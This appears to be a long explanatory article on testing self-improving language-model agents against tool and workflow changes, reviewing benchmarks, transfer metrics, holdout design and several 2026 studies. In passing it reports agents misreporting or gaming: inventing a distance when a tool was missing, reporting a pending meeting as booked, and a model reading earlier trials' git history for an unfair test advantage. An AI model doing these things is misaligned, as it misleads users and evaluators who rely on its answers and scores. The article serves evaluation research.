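# Testing adaptive language-model agents on changes they have not seen

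## What counts as an unseen change for an agent that learns

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a task by calling tools that run searches, edit files, query databases and send messages. An adaptive agent also changes with experience. It saves notes about what worked, writes small procedures for itself or revises its own instructions, and uses them on later tasks. Developers build and test such an agent under one set of conditions and release it into another, where other companies rename functions, redesign websites and tighten rules. A good test would show whether the agent copes with such changes, including kinds that nobody prepared it for. Whether a test can show this depends on what the testers withheld.

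For example, a calendar assistant might book meetings for an office through `create_event`, a tool that takes a title, a start time and a `duration` in minutes. After a month, the assistant has saved a short script for booking recurring meetings and a note that most meetings in this office last 30 minutes. Then the calendar company renames `duration` to `length`, and the script fails.

### The agent under test

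The assistant's next action depends on its model, its harness and its persistent state. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The harness is the set of tools, skills, helper agents and control code through which the model acts. The persistent state is whatever the assistant carries from one task to the next. Here it is the note and the script, but in other agents it can also include prompts or pieces of harness code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats an ordinary agent as a harness and a model working together. An adaptive agent should be treated as including its persistent state as well.

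Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) base their proposal in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* on this point. In their constructed example, a statistics tool starts to require an extra argument. A light user's agent, with no saved skills that depend on the tool, may recover after one failed call. A power user's agent has stored the old call format and a report-writing skill that relies on it, so the same update can spoil work that seems unrelated to statistics. The researchers audited 15 public test protocols and found none that both applied one fixed change to agents with different histories and traced the damage from one component to another. They limit this claim to those 15 protocols and to a deliberately narrow reading of their own conditions.

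"Adaptation" also has a wider meaning. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any improvement to an agent, its tools or their interaction after pretraining, including retraining the weights. In the narrower sense, an adaptive agent changes its stored text or code but not its weights. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) also requires changes to persist across tasks to count as self-evolution. An agent that reflects on a failed attempt and tries again has adapted within a task, but it has self-evolved only if experience changes what it uses in later tasks.

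A skill can belong to either the harness or the agent's state. A booking script is part of the harness if the calendar company ships it, but part of the state if the assistant wrote it. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the harness grows in stages, gives the two separate symbols and evaluates agents with and without carried state. The distinction helps testers tell whether a drop in performance came from changes to the tools or from the agent's own outdated notes.

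### A new case and a new kind

A deployment shift is a difference between the conditions under which developers prepared an agent and those it meets in use. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these differences into shifts of query, action, observation and domain. Within each category, a tester has to distinguish a shift instance from a shift family. For example, renaming the parameter `duration` to `length` is one instance of the family of parameter renamings, and a script can generate thousands more instances.

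Suppose the developers ran the assistant through a hundred renamings, none of them to `length`. It has learned to read the error message, look up the tool's current description and retry, so it can use the same routine for `length` even though the name is new. Now suppose the calendar company instead adds an approval step. `create_event` succeeds and returns the status "pending", but no meeting exists until a manager confirms it. Because no error appears, the assistant doesn't start its routine and reports that the meeting is booked when it is still awaiting approval.

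François Chollet drew a related distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) between system-centric generalisation, to situations the system has not met, and developer-aware generalisation, to situations neither the system nor its developer has met. Under the second, whatever the developer built in counts as preparation. Chollet describes tolerance of anticipated perturbations as adaptation to "known unknowns", and the handling of situations the creators could not have foreseen as adaptation to "unknown unknowns". A new family may still be a known unknown, because a developer may have thought of approval steps, for example, and mentioned them in the assistant's instructions.

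Experiments show the gap between instances and families. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), researchers distilled memory from an agent's failures on 16 tasks, screened it on another 12, and then tested it on 86 tasks not used in any earlier step. The memory helped only where the later tasks still contained the kind of failure it repaired. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) reports a similar limit in visual reinforcement learning without language models, where a component trained on one shift family did not automatically help with unrelated ones.

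Some benchmarks test only whether an agent can reuse what it learned. In *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), every test task uses an ability that the training tasks also require. This fairly tests whether an agent stores and retrieves useful procedures, but a high score is not evidence of how it would handle new families.

### What a claim obliges the tester to hold out

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of generality and state that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training material.

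| Level | Scope of the benchmark | What it must hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under stable conditions | New samples of the same sort | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task whose conditions may drift | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
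| General-purpose | Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

For the calendar assistant, these would be new booking requests, bookings after the tool has changed, calendar tasks it never practised (such as finding a free room), and work unrelated to calendars.

The last column shows how Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 benchmarks in mid-2024. They often had to guess which level the designers intended, and they gave credit for a declared intention to add a suitable holdout. Even with that credit, only five of the 17 passed, and seven had neither a holdout nor an announced plan to add one. The count predates the 2026 benchmarks that include change by design, so it explains why people built them but is little evidence of how good they are.

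ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, held out new rooms and new task instances, but they all came from the six task types used in training. Kapoor and colleagues suggest holding out some of the types. WebArena, which tests agents on clones of websites, had no held-out set. Its leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. STeP reached a user's profile on the Reddit clone by adding a fixed suffix to the web address. That works only until the site changes its address scheme, and WebArena never changed its sites. STeP's developers meant to write policies for known tasks, so they didn't cheat. But a company choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would still have been misled about how well STeP handles changes to a site.

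The rule extends fairly easily from tasks to changes. Claiming that an agent handles renamed parameters requires holding out some renamings, while the broader claim that it handles changes to its tools requires holding out entire families of change.

### Leaks while the test runs

A fixed model remembers nothing from one test question to the next, so a tester only has to divide the material into seen and unseen once. An adaptive agent keeps learning during the test, so material that was unseen at the start can become familiar before the agent is tested on it.

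Information from earlier trials can survive in places the tester thought were cleared. Anthropic advises engineers to start every trial from a clean environment, and reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of past file changes) from earlier trials. This advice has to be adjusted for an adaptive agent, because the test is meant to measure its ability to carry things over. The tester must reset the environment, such as a calendar, but keep the agent's notes and check that they contain no answers to the test.

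An agent can look adaptive on repeated tasks without being able to handle a change. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded a frontier model's successful clicks and keystrokes and had a script of about one megabyte replay them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. An agent with a memory can end up doing what the script did if it stores the steps that worked and repeats them when the same task recurs. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) guards against this by excluding from its transfer results every case in which an agent returns to tasks it had adapted on.

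The order of changes and tasks can also affect an agent's score. WebArena's Reddit clone limits how often an account may post, so posting tasks that follow one another tend to fail. Kapoor and colleagues found that this affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in the evaluation of STeP. If an agent has memory, order matters even on a website without limits. An assistant that meets the approval step first may learn to check the result of every call, and will then score better on the next change than one that met the two in reverse. A tester who runs only one order can't tell whether a good score is due to the agent or the order.

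Feedback is the hardest to police. If the calendar tool replies "unknown field `duration`, did you mean `length`?", the reply contains the solution. If the tester marks each held-out task right or wrong as the agent goes along, the test becomes practice. The researchers behind *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) let agents write memories during 100 training tasks and then read but not write during 50 test tasks. This closes the leak, at the price of forbidding the agent to learn from the change itself, which is often what a tester wants to watch. Frozen memory measures what past experience is worth, and open memory measures recovery as well. Either will do, provided the tester states which one applied and what feedback the agent received. (Developers who have already seen the held-out cases defeat both, hence secret tests, and an agent that relearns only when an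 alarm fires needs an alarm threshold fixed beforehand.)

### Measuring what experience adds

The no-adaptation control is the same agent run without its persistent state. Write S(k, j) for the agent's score on task group j after it has learned from groups 1 to k, and S(0, j) for the control's score. With K groups in all:

- forward transfer to group j = S(j−1, j) − S(0, j)
- backward transfer to group j = S(K, j) − S(j, j)

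Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on a group the agent has not yet learned from. Backward transfer is the effect of all later experience on a group it has already learned from. *LifeMem* (2026) defines backward transfer this way and treats a negative value as forgetting. The meaning of forward transfer varies. In the self-evolving setting of *EvoHarnessBench*, the agent may use practice material from the current stage before its score counts, so forward transfer there includes some learning from that stage.

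The scores below are invented. Each group has 100 booking tasks and keeps its own version of the tool.

| Experience so far | A: original tool | B: renamed field | C: approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| A | 85 | 44 | 42 |
| A and B | 80 | 78 | 47 |
| A, B and C | 74 | 75 | 69 |

Forward transfer to B is 44 − 50, or −6, so the notes about `duration` do harm. Forward transfer to C is 47 − 40, or +7. Backward transfer is −11 for A and −3 for B. About half of the assistant's 41-point drop at the renaming, from 85 to 44, comes from harder tasks, because the control also drops, from 70 to 50. Without the control, the whole drop might be blamed on the notes. By the end, the assistant has forgotten a good deal about A, but it still scores four points higher on A than an assistant with no memory.

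Memory has both raised and lowered agents' success in experiments. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agent without memory solved 39 of 50 held-out tasks and the versions with memory solved 47 to 49. Those tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the gain was measured only on new instances. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* moved memories between different task environments and measured the effect against a fresh frozen agent. Memory from each of three other environments raised success on SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in real software projects, and lowered it on AppWorld, where they operate simulated everyday apps.

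An average can also stay the same when some tasks break and others start working. Suppose the assistant solves 80 tasks before an update and 80 after it, but 12 of the original 80 now fail, including the one where the user's weekly meeting vanished, and 12 others now pass. Qian and colleagues propose measuring this with a regression rate, which is the number of tasks that passed before the change and fail after it, divided by the number that passed before. Here it is 12/80, or 15%.

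### Counting families instead of episodes

The strength of the evidence for a claim about new families of change depends on the number of families in the test, however many episodes the tester runs. Suppose a tester withholds five families and runs 200 episodes of each, 1,000 in all. The assistant succeeds in 80% of episodes with a new required field, 75% with a changed date format, 70% with one call split into two, 45% with an approval step and 30% with a silent change of time zone. The average is 60%.

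If every episode were an independent coin flip, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 57% to 63%. That interval is about right as a forecast for further episodes from these five families. To estimate the result for families in general, the tester has only five observations: 80, 75, 70, 45 and 30. Their standard deviation is 21.5 points, so the standard error of the mean is 21.5/√5, or 9.6. With so few observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from 33% to 87%.

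More episodes hardly help. With F families and n episodes of each, the variance of the average is roughly

σ²(between)/F + σ²(within)/(F × n)

where the first term comes from differences between families and the second from chance within them. In the example the terms are about 90 and 2, in squared percentage points. Ten times as many episodes would shrink only the second, and the standard error would go from 9.6 to 9.5. If the tester instead spread the original 1,000 episodes over twenty families with the same spread of difficulty, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. A clean sweep of five families proves less than it appears to, as well. An agent that copes with only 55% of all families would still pass five out of five about one time in twenty.

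The same problem arises with ordinary tasks. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, puts a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword in one family. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that performance within a family is correlated, so METR gives less weight to families with many tasks. Its later suite has 228 tasks in 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed those data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and call the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong". In their fullest model, a task's difficulty has a part that human working time predicts, a part specific to the task, and a part shared by the whole family, which the coin-flip calculation leaves out.

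### Who draws the families

A sceptic could object that the designer invented the families. If the calendar company replaces `duration: 30` with `end: 10:30`, the change could count as a renamed parameter or as a new family in which the assistant has to do arithmetic. A designer could also get more observations by splitting renamed parameters into renamed times, renamed titles and renamed guest lists. The interval from 33% to 87% treats the five families as a random draw from a larger population, but nobody has a list of all the changes that software companies will make next year. D'Oro and colleagues face the same difficulty with the apps in their benchmark. They treat the apps as a curated set and never resample them, so their intervals describe only those apps.

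Most of this is correct, and no statistical method removes it. The reply is more modest: a division published before the test can at least be disputed. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SWE*, for example, build related tasks by altering one specific demand while they keep the underlying application and repair the same. A critic can check a stated rule like that one against the tasks. The designer, for their part, can no longer redraw the lines after seeing which version flatters the agent. (A tester can publish the rule and still withhold the cases until the test is over.)

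The effect of this dispute on the results is easy to calculate. A critic of the calendar test might argue that the new required field and the changed date format belong to one family, because both produce an error message and the same routine handles both. Merging them leaves four observations (77.5%, 70%, 45% and 30%), which lowers the average to 56% and widens the interval to between 21% and 91%.

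## OpenAgent: does training on some kinds of change help with others?

Developers cannot prepare an agent for every family of change, but they may hope that training on a few families will help with the rest. OpenAgent, a set of tests that Lv and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a way to check this. Its agents have no persistent state and learn only when the researchers train their weights before the test, so the important factor is which kinds of change the training data contained.

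### A sandbox of places and phone numbers

The researchers built a small simulated environment around a database of places in Beijing. Each place has a name, a phone number, coordinates, a district and a category. Random strings replace the real names and numbers so that a model can't answer from memory. The agent has 12 tools, and the main lookups go only from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a phone number, and from a phone number back to a name. To find the phone number of a named place, the agent therefore has to get the coordinates first.

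The 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions concern different places and take between one and six tool calls. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, in two ways. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples in which every tool call succeeds. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the questions and receives a reward based 80% on the right answer and 20% on the right format.

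The researchers test the agent by shifting the query, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole domain. A domain shift changes the first three together, for example from finding places to finding clinics, but keeps the order of steps. The tests have four tiers. Tier 1 tests whether the agent understands altered requests and tool descriptions, and tier 2 tests whether it responds to unexpected replies. Tier 3 changes the rules or the order of steps. Tier 4 covers new domains and tasks that the agent should recognise as impossible.

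Five of the tests matter most here:

- Symbolic drift (tier 1): `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` and works as before.
- Semantic trap (tier 1): `get_adult_cost_by_name` keeps its name, but its description now restricts it to service fees. Ticket prices come from a new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`.
- Tool redirection (tier 2): `search_map_coordinates` replies that it is unavailable and that the agent should use `lookup_location_latlong`.
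- Logic inversion (tier 3): the lookups run the other way round. For example, a tool that turns a name into a phone number replaces the one that turned a phone number into a name.
- Fatal error (tier 4): the distance tool is unavailable and no other tool can do its job. The agent should say that it can't answer.

### How the two training methods fail

The table shows the percentage of the 880 questions that each version answered correctly. For tests that alter one tool at a time, it shows results for the adult-price tool, usually the hardest of the three that the researchers altered.

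| Condition | Untrained | Imitation, 800 steps | Reinforcement learning, 280 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Symbolic drift (the added "1") | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Semantic trap | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Tool redirection | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Empty reply, no error message | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Logic inversion | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New domain (clinics) | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
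| Request padded with small talk | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |

The agent trained by imitation keeps using familiar names and pays little attention to replies. In one logged case, the distance tool returned an error explaining that it now required `mode=3`. The agent trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with the new value. The imitation agent took mode 3 to make one of the two places the "main point", and looked up a name by phone number. Lv and colleagues suggest that this comes from the worked examples. If every reply in training confirms that the last step worked, training gives the model no incentive to use the replies, whereas ignoring an error under reinforcement learning lowers the reward.

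On tool redirection, the researchers also scored how actively each agent tried to correct an error, from 0 to 1. Across the three altered tools, the untrained model scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.72. After 800 steps of imitation it scored 0.12, 0.32 and 0.19, and after reinforcement learning it scored 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The model could already respond to error messages before training. It seems that imitation trained this habit out of it, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it.

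Reinforcement learning is the safer choice for only some kinds of change. Its agent does very well when the error message gives the solution, but an empty reply cuts its accuracy from 91% to 50%, barely above the imitation agent's. With an empty reply, as with the calendar tool's "pending" status, the agent has to notice by itself that something is wrong. Padding a request with small talk hurts the reinforcement-learning agent far more than the imitation agent. Logic inversion reduces the accuracy of both by slightly more than half, and in their transcripts both follow the old order of steps even though the documentation describes the new one.

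The imitation agent refused to answer only 0.2% of the time when it met a fatal error. In one example it reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres that no tool had calculated. The reinforcement-learning agent identified the missing tool and sometimes refused to answer. In another example, though, it assumed a distance of 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". The researchers blame a reward scheme in which every question has an answer and abstaining earns no reward.

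To test whether these failures were quirks of an artificial sandbox, Lv and colleagues replaced the simulated distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the Chinese mapping company Amap and retrained both agents. They found the same trends. This makes it less likely that the sandbox caused the failures, but the test covered only one real tool, and the researchers still introduced the changes themselves.

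### Adding disruptions to the worked examples

The researchers' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, keeps imitation but alters some of the examples. If α is the proportion of altered examples, the training set is

(1 − α) clean examples + α perturbed examples

with α set to 0.3. The perturbations come in three sorts.

Feedback perturbations add an unexpected reply to a successful example. A call followed by its result becomes a call, a reply reporting a change, a corrected call, and then the result. Solvability perturbations replace a result with an unrecoverable error and end the example with a refusal. For symbolic perturbations, a helper model rewrites tool names and descriptions with synonyms and adds noise to them.

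After 800 steps, the improvement is large. The share of unshifted accuracy lost on the semantic trap fell from 50.4% with plain imitation to 4.1% with the new method. The loss fell from 45.3% to 5.3% on tool redirection and from 28.0% to 9.8% on the tier 3 test. Refusals after a fatal error rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Training with 20% or 40% perturbed examples gave slightly worse results on all four measures.

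These losses are proportions of the baseline, not percentage points. On the semantic trap, the plain agent fell from 82.3% to 40.8%, a drop of 41.5 points, or 50.4% of its baseline. If the new method has the same baseline, a loss of 4.1% means that it still answered about 79% of the questions.

### Did the training contain the test?

Lv and colleagues' descriptions of their training data contradict their statement that they generated the perturbations automatically and without knowing which types of variation the test would contain. Their two examples of a feedback perturbation, a redirected tool and a deprecated value, are both tier 2 tests. A solvability perturbation is an unrecoverable error with no alternative tool, which is also how they define the fatal error test. Symbolic perturbations use synonyms and noise in tool names, which are two of the tier 1 tests.

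A narrower claim still holds, that the agent was tested on new instances even of the families of change it had practised, because the training and test questions draw on separate parts of the database. The wording of the errors and the replacement names may also have differed between training and test, but the paper alone isn't enough to tell. Its appendices list the names used in the test but have no section on the training perturbations, and according to the conference abstract, the code was to be released later.

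The 99.6% refusal rate shows that an agent can learn from examples to refuse when a tool is missing, and then do so for places it has never seen. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the agent handles changes nobody foresaw. The semantic trap is a better test of that, because none of the three descriptions includes a familiar tool whose purpose has changed.

### Reading the ablation as a test on left-out families

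Lv and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They trained the model on one kind of perturbation at a time, mainly to show that all three kinds were needed. The same runs can also show whether training on one kind helps with the others. For example, a model trained only on feedback perturbations can be tested on refusing and on coping with renamed tools, which it has not practised.

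The first three columns below give the percentage change in accuracy from the unshifted baseline, and the last gives the refusal rate.

| Training | Tier 1: semantic trap | Tier 2: tool redirection | Tier 3 | Tier 4: refusals after fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Clean examples only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With feedback perturbations | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
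| With solvability perturbations | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| With symbolic perturbations | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

The tier 3 column needs a correction before anyone draws conclusions from it. Lv and colleagues label it logic inversion. For the untrained model and the four stages of plain imitation (200, 400, 600 and 800 steps), it shows losses of 8.5%, 39.9%, 32.5%, 33.0% and 28.0%. These match the detailed appendix results for the new domain to the decimal. The appendix results for logic inversion work out at 31%, 74%, 83%, 81% and 52%. The column almost certainly shows the move from places to clinics, in which case the paper has no evidence that its remedy helps with inverted logic. (The tier 2 column has a smaller problem. Its loss of 45.3% for plain imitation is larger than the appendix results for any of the three redirected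 tools, which are 29%, 21% and 41%.)

Training on feedback perturbations did help with the semantic trap, reducing the loss from 50.4% to 30.1%. This is a bit surprising, since the trap is visible only in the tool's description and the agent gets no error message. Practice with unexpected replies may make a model read everything more carefully, or any departure from the clean examples may make it rely less on familiar names. The second explanation fits the results for solvability perturbations, which reduced the loss by 12 percentage points on the semantic trap and 9 on tool redirection, even though the researchers describe their effect on other tiers as negligible. Symbolic perturbations reduced the loss on tool redirection by 11 points.

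They helped even more in tier 3, where the loss fell from 28.0% to 10.6%. If the column shows the new domain, this result is less impressive than it looks, because the move to clinics renames every tool (`search_map_coordinates` becomes `get_medical_facility_coords`) but keeps the order of steps. An agent that has practised with renamed tools is already prepared for a good part of this test.

Training on either of the other two kinds of perturbation had no clear effect in tier 3. The loss went from 28.0% to 27.0% with feedback perturbations and from 28.0% to 31.7% with solvability perturbations. With 880 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

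Training on other kinds of change hardly helps with refusal. Refusal reached 1.7% after training with feedback perturbations and 2.1% with symbolic ones, against 99.2% when the examples included refusals. Training with feedback perturbations may even teach the agent not to refuse, since those examples always end in success after a second attempt. Training on refusals improved the agent's results on redirected tools, so it didn't make the agent give up on them too soon.

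The carry-over looks weaker when compared with the untrained model. In nine results, a model trained on one kind of perturbation faced a test aimed at another kind or at none, and it never retained a larger share of its accuracy, or refused more often, than the untrained model. On the semantic trap, for example, training on feedback perturbations reduced the loss of accuracy to 30.1%, but the untrained model lost 29.8%. The trained models still answered far more questions correctly, because the untrained one started at only 29%. But training on perturbations may mostly repair the damage done by training on clean examples, rather than prepare the model for new kinds of perturbation.

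### Leaving families out on purpose

A more direct test is to train an agent on several kinds of change and withhold another. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 22 types of perturbation in four groups: noisy text, confusing duplicate tools, misleading information about a tool's name, cost or speed, and runtime errors such as a timeout. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the OpenAgent model, was trained by reinforcement learning on the first three groups but not on runtime errors. In the test, the first tool call always failed, and the agent got full credit if it recovered on its next turn.

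Runtime errors reduced accuracy by 31.5 percentage points for the ordinary version, trained on clean data, and by 23.1 points for the version trained on the other three groups. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence, and the failures support this. The number of failed cases fell from 808 to 702, and the share in which the agent gave up fell from 47% to 34%, while a larger share were wrong calls.

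Comparison with the untrained model again complicates the result, because its score fell by 23.7 points, almost exactly as much as the specially trained model's. The specially trained model still did slightly better on cases with runtime errors, getting 41% right, compared with about 37% for the untrained model and 32% for the ordinary version. Most of its nine-point lead over the ordinary version therefore makes up for accuracy lost in clean training. A version trained by imitation on clean data did worst, with about 2% right, which agrees with OpenAgent's finding that such training teaches a model to ignore replies.

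A second experiment in the same study shows more clearly that training on some families of change can help with another. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on noisy text and duplicate tools, then tested it on misleading tool information. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary version and 16% for the untrained model. When they included misleading information in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on the other families therefore gave 4.2 points, a little over a third of the 11.5-point gain over the ordinary version. But duplicate tools and misleading information are closely related, since both require the agent to choose between similar tools.

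It is uncertain how much of this applies to larger models. OpenAgent tested one model of 7 billion parameters, and the training experiments in *AgentRobustBench* used one of 3 billion. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that larger models can have the same weaknesses. Runtime errors lowered o4-mini's score by 27.6 points, and within one family of models, the version with 32 billion parameters lost more points than the one with 8 billion. These results don't show whether training larger models on some kinds of change would help them with others.

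## Self-improving agents tested with their learning switched off

OpenAgent's models did all their learning before the test, but the calendar assistant keeps learning during it. To find out what it has learned by a given day, a tester has to stop its learning during the measurement. Several studies from 2026 do this by freezing an agent's persistent state.

### The frozen-checkpoint protocol

1. Reserve a set of tasks before the agent starts.
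2. Let the agent work through a separate stream of tasks, updating its notes, skills or harness as usual.
3. Save its complete persistent state at intervals, including once before the first task. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
4. Run every checkpoint on the reserved tasks with all updates disabled, and keep the records of those runs away from the agent.

The first checkpoint is the no-adaptation control. Some learning methods also need tasks for deciding which edits to keep, and these tasks must be separate from the stream and the reserved set.

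### Repairing a failure and generalising from it

Suppose the assistant fails to book a Tuesday meeting because the tool's `duration` field has been renamed `length`. It might save the note "for the Tuesday meeting, use `length`". Or it might save "after an unknown-field error, read the tool's current description", which could also help with tools it has never used. Either note could fix the Tuesday booking, so telling them apart requires a held-out task.

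In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a deliberately harsh setting, where agents start with no stored experience, learn only from failed attempts and never see the grader's verdict. The researchers compared three methods across ten models. ReasoningBank stores short lessons and retrieves relevant ones for later tasks, SkillOpt revises a document of instructions, and Evo-Harness builds up general and specialised guidance in the harness.

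Each model's stream contained only tasks that the model had failed in all three attempts. The streams included up to 200 household tasks from ALFWorld, 50 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench-Verified, 80 purchases in the simulated shop WebShop, and 30 tasks on each of four WebArena-Verified websites. After each update, the agent made one more attempt at each task the update was based on. The repair rate is the share of these tasks that it then solved. The held-out sets had 134 tasks for ALFWorld, 100 for τ²-Bench-Verified, 80 for WebShop, and between 27 and 47 for each website.

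On the four websites, agents repaired between 3.5% and 15.4% of their failures, but most finished at or below their initial held-out score. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, retries earned between 2.5 and 11.8 points out of 100. These are some of the held-out results:

| Model and method | Held-out tasks | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Reddit clone | 25.9 | 7.4 |
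| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Reddit clone | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The second model repaired 11.1% of its failures on the Reddit clone while its held-out score fell by two tasks out of 27, a drop that could easily be chance. The evidence for a gap between repair and generalisation is how often this pattern recurs across models, methods and benchmarks. The gap also persisted when Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks.

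Some repairs are probably luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten without learning anything will fail it four times in a row about 66% of the time, and then has a 10% chance of solving it on the fifth try. A repair rate therefore needs to be compared with the success rate of retries that use no new experience. Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison for five combinations of model, method and benchmark.

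The held-out tasks were also easier than those in the stream. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved over half of the held-out tasks on the Reddit clone before learning, but had failed every task in its stream three times. The test therefore measures whether lessons from tasks a model repeatedly failed help it with ordinary tasks. Those lessons might help more with other hard tasks.

Many of the lessons were wrong. Annotators looked for four kinds of error in the updates, such as blaming the wrong cause or turning a narrow observation into a general rule. Depending on the model, method and benchmark, each kind appeared in 20% to 53% of updates. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its new memory, the agent praised the exhaustive search and recommended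 it for the future.

When the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, repair improved modestly in all five combinations, but in four of them the final held-out score was no better than with no experience. The correct lessons were still tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Agents improved more on held-out tasks when they learned from successes than when they learned from failures, even if they could see the grader's feedback on the failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a successful run shows how to complete a whole task, while a failed run shows only what went wrong. This is plausible, but their success stream consisted of tasks that the model had already solved in all three attempts, so the two streams differed in difficulty as well as outcome.

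### When new tasks and new workflows arrive

Feedback on every run doesn't guarantee generalisation either. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) improved a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, then froze the agent and added 10 new tasks. They compared three methods. GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt after a model has studied its runs, Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the harness code, and RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. All three researchers work at RELAI, the company that developed RELAI-VCL.

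Each agent tried each task twice. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Agent after the first round | 12 practised tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 15/24 | 10/20 | 25/44 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17/24 | 7/20 | 24/44 (54.5%) |
| Meta Harness | 16/24 | 14/20 | 30/44 (68.2%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19/24 | 13/20 | 32/44 (72.7%) |

The paper reports that GEPA fell below the original agent once the new tasks were added. Across all 22 tasks, including the 12 on which GEPA had practised, the difference is a single trial. On the new tasks alone, GEPA scored 35% against the original agent's 50%, a difference of only three trials. GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included named lessons for individual tasks.

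The ranking also changes on the new tasks, where Meta Harness solved one more trial than RELAI-VCL, although according to a caption in the paper only RELAI-VCL showed positive transfer. GEPA reached 72.7% after a second round of optimisation, but that round used all 22 tasks and so left none held out.

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated changes of workflow from changes of environment. They compared ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness, running all agents on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked through blocks of 50 tasks and were told after each task whether they had succeeded. After each block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on 50 to 90 held-out tasks of each kind in the stream, with eight runs per task.

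In the workflow stream, the tools stay the same but the right behaviour changes. Users in the first block leave out necessary details, so the agent has to ask for them. In the second block the requests are complete, and unnecessary questions lower the score. GEPA gained 15.5 points on incomplete requests during the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second. The rewritten prompt told the agent to act at once, and the share of incomplete requests on which it asked for details fell from 29.8% to 11.2%.

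ReasoningBank's gain fell from 12.5 points to 4.5 for another reason. It retrieves the lesson from the most similar past request, and the two kinds of request look almost identical, so it retrieved a lesson from the wrong workflow 52% of the time. Meta-Harness kept its gain, but it rejected at least half of the proposed edits and ended 2 points below its starting score on complete requests.

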